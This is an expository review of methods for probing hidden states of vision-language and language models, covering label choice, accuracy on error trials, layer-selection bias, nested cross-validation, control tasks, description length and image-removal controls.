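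Outvoted information moves the scores toward the correct answer, but too weakly to determine the model's answer. Tripling *a* in the last row corrects the error.

An answer can be both misaligned and outvoted, because misalignment describes directions and outvoting describes the result on a particular trial. In the original example, the model's weights (0.2, 1) point 79 degrees away from the axis of a, and a is outvoted because its weight is only 0.2. The score would also be −0.3 if both weights were 1 and the state were (0.2, −0.5), but then the answer would be outvoted because the state encodes it weakly. Probing cannot distinguish these cases, since training can give the probe whatever weight a small signal needs. In a real VLM, the layers after the probed state are also nonlinear, so the effective weight on a can change from one question to the next.

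### Why models carry information they do not need

Probe results would be easier to interpret if networks kept only the information their task requires. In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) tested whether networks do this, using ones that learned to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. From a large training set, they selected the 69,652 pairs whose main verbs were both in the past tense. Tense is the same in all these pairs, so a network trained on them gains nothing from representing it. For comparison, they trained the same kind of network on an equally large sample with mixed tenses.

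They then trained a probe, a small neural network, to tell past from present tense in new sentences. For one type of sentence encoder, the probe was 82.8% accurate after past-tense training and 82.9% after mixed training, where guessing would give 50%. Results were similar when the probe predicted whether the subject was singular or plural (78.8% and 79.5%) and whether the object was (75.5% and 76.1%). The words that reveal the property in the test sentences did not appear in the probe's training set, so the probe could not have memorised them. The automatic labels used to select past-tense pairs agreed with the benchmark's own in only 89% of cases, but a few stray examples are unlikely to explain such a close match.

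Much of the information came from the networks' initial word vectors, which had been trained earlier on other text. With random initial vectors, the two accuracies for tense fell to 63.1% and 63.8%, still above chance and almost equal. In a synthetic version, the networks had to compare the first letters of two strings, and Ravichander and colleagues inserted the letter "c" into half of the strings at random. The letter was irrelevant to the task, yet probes detected it considerably more often than chance. Networks with smaller hidden states retained less of this information.

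These networks were small and predate the models in today's VLMs, but VLMs have features that should make leftover information more likely. Each layer adds its result to the existing vector, so earlier content stays unless a layer cancels it. Fedzechkina and colleagues cite research suggesting that such residual connections hinder compression. When the image comes first, the states at its positions also have to serve any question that follows. The colours of the nodes are leftover information for a question about the direction of an arrow, but one of them may be the answer to the next question. Answers should therefore be decodable at image positions even if the model fails to use them for the question at hand.

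Elazar and colleagues (2021) used amnesic probing, which removes a decoded property, and found that probe accuracy did not correlate with the property's importance to the task, according to Truong (2026) in *Response-Relevant Information Is Not Sufficient for Neural Training-State Equivalence*.

### Right answers just before the output

On error trials, finding the right answer in the final state at the last position is particularly informative, because only the output head comes after that state. In *Attention Deficits in Language Models*, Karim, Sheaib and colleagues (2026) probed this state in text-only language models to study what they call procedural hallucinations, errors in which a model fails to report a value that the prompt determines. A typical prompt sets KEY1 to "apple" and KEY2 to "banana", adds filler text after each, and asks for KEY1. To provoke errors, they repeated the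 competing word twelve times in the filler. With about 50 candidate words, guessing would be right 2% of the time.

With 256 tokens of filler after each assignment, Qwen2.5 3B gave the right word in 20.0% of trials. In 64.1% of its errors, it gave another of the candidate words. On these errors, a linear probe on the final state recovered the right word with an accuracy of 0.739. The probe had only 400 training trials, about eight per word. A probe on a middle layer reached 0.083, so the word either reached the last position or became linearly readable there only in later layers.

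The headline figure is the highest of four, and in the other three conditions the probe failed on well over half of the errors it was tested on. With 512 tokens of filler, its accuracy on the same type of error fell to 0.390. In a harder task, where the prompt gave one key three values in turn and asked for the first, accuracy was 0.354 with the shorter filler and 0.124 with the longer.

Karim and colleagues formalise "present but not used" with two quantities. Available information is the mutual information between the right word and the hidden state, and used information is the mutual information between the right word and the model's choice among the candidates. If a probe's prediction carries more information about the right word than the model's choice, the model has provably left available information unused. For the easiest condition, they estimate at least 0.45 nats of used information,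 out of a possible 3.9. The same formula gives about 2.32 nats for the probe on the error trials, which they treat as a rough guide rather than a bound.

The proof is sound, but the original prompt would pass the same test, since a simple text search for KEY1 finds the right word every time. The experiment is informative because the word was linearly encoded in the state that the output head takes as input. Under the paper's definition, information can also affect the scores without counting as used. If b in the two-number example always lay outside the range from −0.2 to 0.2, the model's choice would carry no information about a, so a would count as entirely unused even though it shifts the score on every trial.

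Since the output head reads this state directly, a missing path cannot explain the errors. The scores suggest outvoting. In a separate run with 256 tokens of filler and almost the same accuracy, the right word trailed the best wrong candidate by an average of 1.02 logits, or odds of about 2.8 to 1 against it. With 512 tokens, it trailed by 5.75 logits. These averages include the correct trials and do not show whether the right word came second on each error, so they do not establish how much of the deficit comes from misalignment.

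Karim and colleagues also looked for the components responsible. They took the output of one component at a time from runs with random filler, which the model answered correctly, and inserted it into runs with the repeated competitor. In the instruction-tuned version of Qwen2.5 3B, inserting the attention output of one late layer restored 18% of the lost margin. Inserting the MLP output of the last layer lowered the margin further, by 20% of the amount originally lost. They conclude that late MLPs corrupt the right answer. The MLP result fits this conclusion poorly, because if the MLP's output in the failing runs had caused the errors, replacing it with the output from a successful run should have raised the margin.

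In another test, Karim and colleagues restated the correct assignment every 128 tokens. With 1,024 tokens of filler, this raised Qwen2.5 3B's score from 0 to 399 correct answers out of 400, so the model can do the task when the evidence is near the question. But restating the assignment adds new copies of the answer to the prompt, so it does not test whether the model could use the information already in its final state. The prompts are also all artificial, and Karim and colleagues leave open whether the same mechanism explains errors in ordinary long documents. The study shows that a model can give a wrong answer even when the correct one is linearly readable just before the output, but its results can't be used to estimate how often this happens when VLMs process images.

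### Answers that the model finds and the probe misses

Ravichander and colleagues suggest that a negative probe result can mean more than a positive one, but *Decoder-as-a-Probe* gives reason for caution with negative results too. It tested linear readouts on the image vectors that enter the language model of Qwen3-VL 4B, averaged over the object in question. The readouts classified whether each of 570 attributes, such as "laughing" or "black-haired", applied to the object, using 16 positive and 16 negative examples. The trained linear probe was right 69.6% of the time and the model 83.0%. When the task was to name the object from four options, the probe did better than the model, at 86.8% against 82.3%.

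With the same image vectors, the probe thus did better on one kind of question and the model on another. According to *Decoder-as-a-Probe*, a probe with few labelled examples relies on the most prominent information in the vectors, which is the object's identity. More examples might have narrowed the gap on the other attributes. Among the five attributes with the widest gaps, dilution through averaging could explain the gap for "black-haired" (93.9% for the model and 61.0% for the best linear readout). It explains the gap for "pale blue" (93.5% and 65.2%) less convincingly, since a colour often covers most of an object.

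The method that gives the paper its name builds a linear classifier from the model itself. For a fixed question, it calculates how the final state at the last position responds to small changes in the image vectors, and averages this response over sample images. The result is a matrix J that turns an image vector v into an approximate change in the final state. The score for an answer with the output vector u is then

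u · J(v − v₀)

where v₀ is the average image vector in the sample. The directions of this classifier approximate the ones that the model reads, whereas a trained probe's directions are whichever ones best predict the labels.

On the 570 attributes, this linear classifier derived from the model gave the same answer as the model in 76.0% of cases. The trained probe agreed with the model in 68.2%, and always giving the model's most frequent answer for each attribute would have agreed in 58.6%. The derived classifier uses one average vector for the object and the same matrix for every image, while the model can respond differently to individual patches and combine them nonlinearly.

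## Choosing the label, the trials and the layer

A probe learns to predict whatever label it is trained on, so interpreting its accuracy requires knowing the label. Suppose a VLM sees a picture of an ostrich with three legs, has to choose the number of legs from "A. two, B. three, C. four, D. five", and answers A. A researcher could train a probe to predict the content of the right answer ("three"), its option letter (B), the model's own output (A), or whether the model is right (no). Only the first two bear directly on the claim that the model had the right answer internally. Even then, a result can mislead if most of the probe's successes are on questions the model also got right, or if the researcher tried hundreds of layers and positions and reported the best.

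### Answer content and option letters

An option letter has meaning only within one prompt, so a model may choose an option before it links that option to a letter. Wong, Nouwen and Gatt (2026), in *When Models Decide and When They Bind*, found this order in two text-only language models, Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen3 8B. They trained probes to identify the correct option in four-option school science questions. In the original prompts the first option was always A and the second always B, so a probe could learn either an option's letter or its place in the list. They then shuffled the letters without moving the options and retested the same probes.

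Immediately after the last option, probes on the middle layers still predicted the correct option's place in the list, but their accuracy on its new letter collapsed. At the words leading up to the answer, probes on late layers predicted the new letter almost perfectly and no longer predicted the place. A probe for the letter can therefore fail at a token where the correct option is already decodable. To test whether a VLM's states contain the number of legs, researchers should use the number itself as the label and shuffle the options, so that neither the letter nor the place in the list predicts it.

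Wong and colleagues sometimes describe their label as the correct option and sometimes as the option the model chooses. These are the same when the model answers correctly and different when it errs, so the choice hardly matters on an easy task.

### The model's own output

*EgoArgus* (Tang, Liu and Yen, 2026) is a benchmark that pairs first-person videos with conversations. In its contradictory questions, a speaker makes a false claim about the scene and the video shows the right answer. Tang and colleagues trained a probe for every layer of four VLMs, using the state at the last position. They chose the model's output as the label, so each probe was trained to predict the model's own probabilities for A, B, C and D.

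In Qwen3.5 2B, the accuracy of a probe trained to predict the model's choice rose from 49.5% at layer 15 to 94.5% at layer 16, where it reached 100% on the contradictory questions in the test set. The model answered only 16% of the contradictory questions correctly. A probe that always predicts the model's choice finds the right answer only when the model does. A reader who mistook the 100% for accuracy on the right answer would conclude that the model had recognized the false claims but not said so, which the experiment does not show.

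With this label, high accuracy near the end of the network is also expected, since a linear probe with the output head's own weights would match the model's choice. The layer at which the choice becomes decodable is more informative. In all four models, the choice became decodable abruptly, about two thirds of the way through the language model.

Researchers can train probes to predict the model's output and compare them with probes for the right answer. *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models* (2025) used the same kind of probe for the model's output and for the true result. *The Count Is There, but Misaligned* (2026) used separate probes for the true count, the stated count and whether there was an error. If the probes for the right answer and for the output both do well on error trials, and the task has more than two possible answers, the state contains information about the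 right answer beyond what the output reveals.

### Whether the model is right

In *Can VLMs Recall Factual Associations From Visual References?*, Ashok, Chaubey and colleagues (2025) asked seven VLMs for facts about things in pictures, such as the year Stonehenge gained legal protection. They kept only questions for which the model could name the object in the picture and answer correctly when the text named it, and they dropped questions the model could answer without the picture. The models still averaged 42.1% accuracy when they had to rely on the picture, compared with 84.7% when they had only the name.

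A linear probe on layer 20 of one LLaVA model then predicted whether the answer would be wrong. It was 92.6% to 99.3% accurate on four datasets, compared with 52.8% to 81.5% for always predicting the more common outcome. The probe does not predict the year itself. Ashok and colleagues suspect that the model fails when its state lacks the information, or a strong enough signal, to trigger recall of the fact. If so, the probe may succeed because the right answer is missing from the state, rather than present but unused.

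Such probes are useful as a warning even if the model never uses the signal, because a person or another program can act on it. Ashok and colleagues tested this on OKVQA, a benchmark of questions that need everyday knowledge about an image. They trained a probe on three of their own datasets and used it to decide which OKVQA answers to withhold. With a baseline that relied on the probabilities of the answer's tokens, they let through 58.0% of the answers, of which 42.1% were wrong. With the probe, they let through 66.6%, of which 39.2% were wrong. The improvement is modest, and using the probe this way requires no claim about what the model knows.

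A probe for correctness can also succeed by recognising hard questions. In *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* (2026), a probe predicted whether a language model's code would pass its tests before the model had written any of it. The probe's AUC was 0.881, while prompt length alone gave 0.657. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) removes the influence of difficulty by comparing right and wrong answers to the same question. Early in the model's reasoning, the hidden states added little to a measure of difficulty in comparisons across questions, but they still separated right from wrong answers to the same question.

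A probe for the content of the answer can also warn of errors. Ravulapalli, Chadha and Hari (2026), in *Legible Failures*, gave text-only language models a list of eight word pairs, followed by random filler, and asked for the partner of one word. They scored each answer by the probe's confidence, making the score negative if the probe disagreed with the model. Across 16 models, this score separated right from wrong answers better than the model's own confidence, with an AUC 0.079 higher on average. Without the sign change, the probe's confidence improved on the model's by only 0.003, which is within the margin of error. Unlike a probe for correctness, this method also supplies an alternative answer.

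In *The First to Know*, Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2024) trained linear probes on the output scores for the first word of a reply, in seven VLMs of the LLaVA-1.5 generation. Most labels described the input, such as whether a question was unanswerable or was a jailbreaking attack, meant to elicit harmful content. The probes also predicted whether the model's answers to 1,000 maths problems were right, and did so better than the model did when asked to judge its own answers.

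Little of the signal that Zhao and colleagues called hidden knowledge required a VLM. A probe on CLIP's representation of the question text alone identified the attacks with 89.8% accuracy, compared with 90.1% for a probe on LLaVA's output scores. The attacks contained telltale phrases, and Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that the datasets may be much easier than intended.

### Why accuracy on error trials matters

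Suppose a model answers 600 of 1,000 questions correctly and a probe for the right answer gets 800 correct. The claim that the model has a hidden answer is about the 400 questions it got wrong, and the overall figures don't determine the probe's accuracy on those questions. If the probe is correct on 570 of the 600 questions the model got right, its other 230 correct predictions are among the 400 the model got wrong, an accuracy of 57.5%.

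With the same totals, the probe's accuracy on the questions the model got wrong could be anywhere from 50%, the minimum that the two overall accuracies allow, to 100%, if all 200 of the probe's mistakes fell on questions the model got right. In a yes/no task, 57.5% is only slightly better than guessing, but with four options it would be a strong result. Researchers can report this figure without further experiments, since they already have the probe's and the model's predictions for every question.

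Ravulapalli and colleagues scored their probes this way. They decided in advance not to report accuracy on errors for models with fewer than 30 expected errors in the 200-question test set. Even with 30 errors, the standard error is 9 percentage points when accuracy is 50%. Two of the 16 models fell below the limit, including Qwen2.5 14B, which was right 97.9% of the time and made about four errors. A model that is right 98% of the time would need 1,500 test questions to produce 30 errors, so test sets have to grow as models improve.

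In the other 14 models, the probe's accuracy on errors averaged 19.6 points above the 12.5% expected from guessing among the eight listed partners. The median accuracy was 29% and the highest was 65%, so in a typical model the probe still failed to decode the right word on about seven errors in ten.

The probe's own mistakes add uncertainty to any estimate of how often a model answers wrongly even though the correct answer is decodable. Veikherman and colleagues estimate that 84.4% of LLaVA's errors and 70.0% of Qwen's involve unused evidence. After accounting for probe mistakes with theoretical bounds, they put these shares at no less than 77.5% and 61.0%, respectively.

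### Two traps in yes/no tasks

When a question has only two possible answers, the correct answer on every error trial is the one the model did not give. A probe trained only on error trials can therefore learn to read the model's output and reverse it. At the final state of the last position, the direction u(no) − u(yes) does this perfectly, even if the state contains no information from the image.

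When a model answers a question with k options incorrectly, a probe that excludes the model's choice and guesses among the others has a 1 in k − 1 chance of being right. With four options, that is 33%, compared with 25% for guessing among all four. Karim and colleagues trained their probe only on errors, but they had about 50 candidate words. Excluding one of them raises the chance of a correct guess from 2.00% to 2.04%, which cannot explain the probe's 73.9% accuracy.

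The simplest remedy is to train the probe on all questions and score it on the errors. If the model is right 60% of the time, copying its output gives the right label for 60% of the training questions, while reversing it does so for only 40%. Training then favours copying, which scores 0% on the errors. Another is to choose the training questions so that the model is right on half of the questions with each correct answer. Its output then carries no information about the correct answer. Researchers who have already trained a probe on errors alone can test it on questions the model got right, where a probe that reverses the output will always be wrong.

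Training the probe on all questions makes the test strict, because a probe that partly predicts the model's output can score below 50% on the questions the model gets wrong, even if it also uses some evidence from the image. A poor score therefore does not prove that the evidence is absent.

A readout can also score well without using any information at all. Suppose a VLM often answers "no" when asked about objects that are in the picture, and a researcher collects these errors to test whether the objects are decodable. The right answer is always "yes", so a readout that always gives "yes" scores 100%. Zhao and colleagues noticed the same weakness in a safety benchmark that contained only jailbreaking attacks, so a model that refused every request would have got a perfect score. They generated 1,800 harmless questions in the same style to balance it.

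Researchers can fix this for a probe by including both wrong "yes" and wrong "no" answers from the model, and reporting the probe's accuracy separately for each right answer. A probe that always says "yes" then scores 100% when the right answer is "yes" and 0% when it is "no", an average of 50%. If the model never wrongly answers "yes", the researcher can at least check that the readout gives "no" for pictures without the object. Breaking accuracy down by both right answer and model output exposes all of these shortcuts. The table gives the accuracy of four idealised readouts.

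| Readout | Right answer "yes", model "yes" | Right answer "no", model "no" | Right answer "yes", model "no" | Right answer "no", model "yes" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always "yes" | 100% | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Copies the model's output | 100% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Reverses the model's output | 0% | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Finds the right answer | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

### The best of many layers and positions

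Even a useless probe will sometimes do well on a small test set. On 200 yes/no questions, the measured accuracy of a probe whose true accuracy is 50% has a standard deviation of

√(0.5 × 0.5 / 200) ≈ 3.5 percentage points

A useless probe with a 50% chance of being right on each of 200 questions would score at least 61% about once in 850 tries. But a researcher who probes 36 layers at 14 positions makes about 500 tries. If the results are independent, the best of 500 lies on average about three standard deviations above the mean, so it will score about 61% by luck. The problem is worse on error trials because there are fewer of them. If the model is right on 60% of the 200 questions, only 80 errors remain, and the best of 500 useless probes will score about 67% on them.

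In practice, the inflation is usually smaller, because neighbouring layers have similar states and their probes make similar mistakes. *Character Information in Language Models* (2026) probed 12 layers of each model and found that choosing the best layer on the test data raised accuracy by 0.1 to 1.9 percentage points on average, depending on the task. The effect was larger in *Controlled Evaluation of EEG Foundation Models* (2026), a study of networks that process recordings of brain activity. In 36 comparisons, choosing the layer on the test data raised the best score by 0.034 on average and by as much as 0.191. In nine of them, a middle layer appeared to do better than the network's output, but choosing the layer on separate validation data removed the advantage. Claims that a VLM has the right answer in its middle layers and loses it later can be wrong for the same reason.

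Nested cross-validation avoids the problem without requiring a large separate test set. With 200 questions, it could work as follows:

1. Divide the questions into five outer folds of 40 and set one fold aside.
2. Divide the other 160 questions into four inner folds of 40. For every combination of layer and position, train a probe on three of these folds and test it on the fourth, until each has served as the test fold once.
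3. Choose the combination with the best average accuracy. Train a new probe there on all 160 questions and test it once on the 40 set aside.
4. Repeat the procedure with each of the other outer folds set aside, and average the five results.

If all 500 combinations are useless, the final figure will be close to 50%, because a lucky result in the inner folds does not carry over to the 40 outer questions. The procedure requires about 10,000 probes, which is feasible because linear probes train quickly. The five rounds may select different layers, so the result measures the whole procedure and is weak evidence about any particular layer. Ravulapalli and colleagues, who used one three-way split per run instead of nested folds, found that the selected layer changed between repetitions in 10 of their 16 models. A curve of accuracy by layer can still show where information becomes decodable, but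 its highest point is a selected value and should not be the headline result.

Nested cross-validation changes the score little when there are few options to choose from. For probes that predict whether Qwen2 7B's answers are correct, *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) reports an AUC of 0.905 with nested cross-validation and 0.910 without it. The inner folds were used to choose among only ten values of one setting, far fewer options than in a search over hundreds of layers and positions.

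Related examples also have to stay in the same fold. Wong and colleagues put all four options of a question in the same fold, and *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) does the same with all the states from one chain of reasoning. In the data of Ashok and colleagues, five pictures of the same object share one question, and the paper does not explain how these were divided between training and testing. If some were in each set, the probe could have learned which questions the model tends to get wrong and applied this to new pictures of the same object. This could be one reason its accuracy was above 92% on their own datasets but only 64.3% on OKVQA, where always predicting the more common outcome would have scored 51.3%.

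## Ruling out the probe and the question text as the source of the answer

Even when a probe can predict the right answer on error trials, at a layer chosen without the test data, its accuracy may still come from something other than the image. The probe may have memorised labels for words or objects that recur in the training and test questions, or its predictions may depend on the wording of the question. Researchers test for memorisation by training the same kind of probe on arbitrary labels or on the states of an untrained network. They test for reliance on the question text by removing or changing the image.

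### Control tasks

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured how well a probe can memorise. They used ELMo, a language model from 2018 that gives each word in a sentence a vector reflecting its context. The real task was to predict a word's part of speech from its vector, with 45 possible tags. The control task works like this:

1. For every distinct word in the vocabulary, draw one of the 45 tags at random, with the frequencies the tags have in real text. "Dog" might become a preposition.
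2. Give every occurrence of the word that tag, in the training and evaluation sentences alike.
3. Train the same kind of probe on the same vectors to predict the arbitrary tags.
4. Subtract its held-out accuracy from the accuracy on the real tags. The difference is the probe's selectivity.

Hewitt and Liang made up the tags after ELMo was trained, so ELMo cannot have learned them. The probe can predict a tag only by identifying the word and using the tag paired with it in the probe's own training data, so its predictions for new words are guesses.

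| Probe | Real tags | Arbitrary tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Linear, limited to rank 10 | 97.0% | 64.0% | 33.0 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The linear probe and the large nonlinear one differ by 0.1 points on the real tags and by 21.6 points on the arbitrary ones. Dropout, a popular way to keep probes simple, switches off random units during training. It slightly lowered the nonlinear probe's selectivity, to 4.1. Shrinking the probe's hidden layer worked much better. On a second task, finding the word that each word depends on grammatically, the large nonlinear probe was more accurate with arbitrary labels (93.0%) than with real ones (92.3%).

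High accuracy on a control task shows that the probe could have memorised answers in the real task, but not that it did. Memorising would have worked well for parts of speech. In *Language Modeling Teaches You More Syntax than Translation Does*, Zhang and Bowman (2018) got 89.9% of tags right by giving each word its most common tag.

Control tasks can also change how we interpret differences between layers. The linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but its selectivity was higher on the second (31.4, against 26.0 on the first). Hewitt and Liang suggest that the first layer makes words easier to identify, and that the probe uses word identity to predict the tag. In a VLM, a fall in probe accuracy towards the late layers could likewise mean that objects have become harder to identify, even if those layers still encode the answer.

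Pimentel and colleagues object that the control task is unlike the real one. In real text "love" can be a noun or a verb, but in the control task it always has the same tag, so the best strategy is simply to memorise each word's tag. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), a probe that works by prompting the language model got 74.48% of arbitrary tags right, only 19.80 points below its accuracy on real tags. By this measure it was the least selective probe in the study, although another test had ranked it the most selective. The paper questions the assumption that the vectors contain nothing relevant to the control task if its labels are random. A word's arbitrary tag depends on the word's identity, which the vectors do contain, so control accuracy reflects the vectors as well as the probe. Selectivity is therefore most informative for comparing probes on the same vectors.

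### Why shuffled labels are a weaker check

Many studies shuffle the labels instead, so that each example gets a random label of its own. They retrain the probe, find accuracy near chance, and take this as evidence that the probe did not simply learn the task itself. But the result would be near chance for any probe. If K labels are equally frequent and each held-out label is independent of the hidden state, the probability of a correct prediction is

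Σₖ P(prediction = k) × 1/K = 1/K

The formula does not include the probe's size or type. A lookup table that stores every training example scores 50% on shuffled yes/no labels, the same as a linear probe. Hewitt and Liang's large nonlinear probe, which got 92.8% of the arbitrary tags right, would have done no better than guessing if every occurrence of a word had received its own random tag.

Shuffling the labels is still worthwhile because it exposes mistakes in the evaluation. Suppose a researcher duplicates some examples to balance the classes before splitting the data into training and test sets. If they shuffle the labels between these two steps and give all copies of an example the same label, some examples end up in both sets with the same random label, and accuracy rises above chance. Accuracy also rises, with shuffled or real labels, if the researcher uses the test data to choose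 the layer.

However, the shuffle can miss leaks between related examples. If a dataset contains five pictures of the same statue, shuffling gives each picture its own label, so recognising the statue no longer helps the probe. A control task instead gives all five pictures the same random label, so a probe that recognises the statue can use the pictures in the training set to predict the label of the held-out ones.

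*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* uses both methods. Its probes predict whether patching a state from a chain of reasoning will succeed. Patching succeeds more often with states from early in the chain. One control gives all states at the same position in the chain the same random label, so a probe can succeed only by identifying the position. The other shuffles the real labels among the states at each position. All 50 probes in the main results had a higher AUC than this shuffled control, by an average of 0.284 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 for Qwen 2.5 7B. The probes could therefore distinguish successful states from unsuccessful ones at the same position.

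Other papers blur the distinction between a control task and a label shuffle. Barez and colleagues describe a control task as random labels on inputs, without the rule that a recurring item keeps its label. *Have I Seen Enough?* (Ben-Ami, Cohen and Baskin, 2026) trains probes on video VLMs to predict whether the frames shown so far contain the evidence needed to answer a question. It cites Hewitt and Liang on the need to separate what a model represents from what a probe learns, but its basic check is to shuffle labels within groups of examples. With shuffled labels, the AUC ranged from 0.484 to 0.578 across nine evaluations. The highest value may reflect differences between groups, which a shuffle within groups does not remove.

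None of these values measures whether a probe has memorised its training data. Ben-Ami and colleagues guarded against this better by keeping all clips from a video on the same side of the split between training and test data. In one experiment they also tested each probe on objects absent from its training set.

### A control task for pictures

Hewitt and Liang could use words as the recurring items. In a VLM study, combinations of an object and a colour can serve the same purpose. Suppose the real task is to answer questions such as "Is the red mug to the left of the plate?" from generated pictures with 20 objects in 8 colours, which makes 160 combinations. A control task could work as follows:

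1. Generate many pictures of each combination, with the object equally often on the left and on the right.
2. Toss a coin once for each combination. A red mug might always be "yes" and a blue mug always "no", wherever they are.
3. Put pictures of every combination into both the training and the test set, with different positions and backgrounds.
4. Train the same kind of probe on these labels, at the same layer and position and with the same settings as for the real task.
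5. Repeat this with about 20 new sets of coin tosses, and subtract the average accuracy from the accuracy on the real task.

If the probe scores 90% on the real task and 55% on the control task, it has little capacity to memorise these combinations, but if it scores 88% on the control task, it could have memorised them. Memorising would not help with the real task in these pictures, because a red mug is on the left as often as on the right. It would often help with ordinary photographs, since most bananas are yellow and most dogs have four legs.

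Combinations make a harder test than single objects. A linear probe can easily learn arbitrary labels for 20 objects. But suppose that the hidden state is the sum of a vector for the object and a vector for the colour. The probe's score for "yes" is then also a sum of one number for the object, one for the colour and a constant. This means that

score(red mug) + score(blue chair) = score(blue mug) + score(red chair)

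so a linear probe cannot label the two combinations on the left "yes" and the two on the right "no". A nonlinear probe can. To the extent that a VLM stores objects and colours in this way, the control task will separate probes that can only read the two features from probes that can memorise their combinations.

Researchers who cannot generate pictures can instead train the probe on some objects and test it on others, where memorised labels don't help. Ravichander and colleagues held out words in the same way in their study of verb tense. Holding out objects is simpler than a control task and often more convincing, but a probe can fail this test even when the answer is decodable, if the model encodes the answer differently for different objects.

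### Description length and untrained networks

Accuracy hides how much effort a probe needs to reach it. Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, measure this effort as the number of bits it takes to transmit the labels to someone who already has the hidden states. In their online code, the sender transmits the first t₁ labels at a fixed cost of log₂ K bits each. Sender and receiver then train the same probe on these labels, and the sender uses its predictions to encode the next batch more cheaply. They retrain on everything sent so far and continue to the end of the data. The total is

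L = t₁ log₂ K − Σ log₂ p(correct label | hidden state)

where the sum runs over all later labels, and p comes from the probe trained on the batches before. A yes/no label costs one bit if the probe gives it a probability of 0.5, and 0.15 bits at a probability of 0.9. A probe that finds a simple rule early makes most of the data cheap to send. One that has to memorise each word or object keeps paying for items it has not yet seen.

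Voita and Titov repeated Hewitt and Liang's experiment using description length. On ELMo's lowest layer, where the vectors do not yet reflect context, a large nonlinear probe was more accurate on the arbitrary tags (96.3%) than on the real ones (93.7%), but the arbitrary tags took 302 kilobits to send and the real ones took 173. On the next layer, the arbitrary tags took 515 kilobits and the real ones 96. Across ten probe settings on the lowest layer, accuracy was higher for the arbitrary tags in eight, while the description length was shorter for the real tags in all ten.

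Researchers can also run the probe on a network whose weights are still random. Zhang and Bowman did this with LSTMs, an older type of language model that reads one word at a time. A probe on the states of an untrained LSTM predicted parts of speech with 93.8% accuracy, compared with about 97% for the best trained ones. Random weights scramble the input without destroying it, and a probe with enough labelled examples can learn to undo the scrambling. With only 1% of the labelled sentences, the probe's accuracy on the untrained LSTM fell to 74.5%, well below the 94.8% for the best trained one and below the 81.8% from giving each word its most frequent tag.

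Zhang and Bowman suspected that the probe on the untrained network was recognising nearby words and memorising the tags that went with them. To test this, they trained probes to identify a nearby word from a network's state at a given word. Probes on the untrained network did better than those on any trained network, which supports their explanation.

Description length separates trained from untrained networks more clearly than accuracy does. Voita and Titov kept ELMo's trained word vectors and replaced the weights above them with random ones. A probe on the first random layer was 95.7% accurate at identifying parts of speech, against 97.8% for the trained model, but encoding the labels took 294 kilobits instead of 192. But in a task about which expressions refer to the same thing, one of their two ways of computing description length gave a slightly longer result for the trained model's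 second layer (56.8 kilobits) than for the random model's (54.3 kilobits).

In a VLM, the result depends on which weights the researcher randomises, and the most useful comparison randomises only the language model while keeping the trained vision encoder and projector. Even random attention mixes some of the image vectors into the last position. If a probe at that position scores 90% with random weights and 92% with trained ones, the answer was already easy to extract from the image vectors, and the score does not show that the language model computed it. Researchers should repeat the comparison with less training data, because a probe trained on 100,000 labelled examples, as in most of the tasks of Kawasaki and colleagues, could learn to unscramble the states itself.

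### Removing or changing the picture

Control tasks and untrained networks do not show whether the right answer came from the picture or the question text. The table lists the main controls that test this.

| Control | What the researcher does | Explanation it can rule out | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question-only states | Runs the model without a picture and trains the same kind of probe | The question predicts the answer | Without a picture, the model may process the question differently |
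| Blank image | Uses a plain black image of the same size | The same, with the image positions kept | A plain image is unlike the model's usual input |
| Noise image | Uses random pixels | The result depends on the image being uniform | Noise is unusual too |
| Swapped image | Uses the picture from another question | The question plus any ordinary picture is enough | The new picture may happen to fit the old answer |
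| Pixel statistics | Trains a classifier on brightness, colour or motion | Pictures with different answers differ in simple ways | Subtler cues, such as typical backgrounds |
| Vision-encoder states | Trains a probe on the encoder's output | The language model made the answer decodable | Whether the language model uses it |
| Matched pictures | Asks the same question about two pictures that differ in one fact | Anything that is the same in both, including the question | Anything that changes along with the fact |

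Researchers can replace the picture with a blank, noise or swapped image and use the model's resulting hidden states in two ways. Training a new probe on these states shows how well the text predicts the answer. Applying the original probe to them shows whether that probe relied on the text. In both cases, the researchers score the predictions against the right answers for the original pictures.

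### What the text alone reveals

The accuracy of a question-only probe replaces chance as the baseline. In the spelling task of Kawasaki and colleagues, such a probe might score well above 50% because odd spellings usually went with the answer "no". A simple classifier trained on the words of the question and the answer options could be used instead and needs less compute, but it can miss information that a language model would extract from the same words.

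Researchers should also calculate the question-only baseline on the error trials alone. If most errors follow the language prior, the question-only probe will tend to make the same mistakes as the model, and its accuracy on those trials may be below chance. A full-input probe that gets these trials right then probably uses the image. If the errors have other causes, the question-only probe may do well on them, so a high score for the full-input probe is weaker evidence that it uses the image.

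Asking the model to answer without the picture is not enough to rule out the question text as the source of a probe's answer. Singla, Garg and colleagues tested six open VLMs this way in *Do Vision-Language Models See or Guess?* (2026). The models answered 40% to 69% of the benchmark's original questions correctly with the picture and 5% to 9% without it. Singla and colleagues conclude that the text does not give the answers away. But a probe learns from labelled examples, so it can pick up regularities that the VLM never had a chance to learn, such as "two" being the most common count in a dataset. A model may also decline to answer without a picture, even when the question makes one answer likely.

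In *Mirage Probes*, Ben-Levi, Goldfeder and colleagues (2026) show how much a text baseline can matter. They studied mirages, which are replies that appear to describe a picture but that the model would also have given without it. To label each reply, they ran the model without the picture. The reply was a mirage if the model gave the same answer in similar words, and a non-mirage if the model said it could not answer. They then trained probes to predict this label from the model's states in the run with the picture. The label concerns the model's reliance on the picture, not which answer is right.

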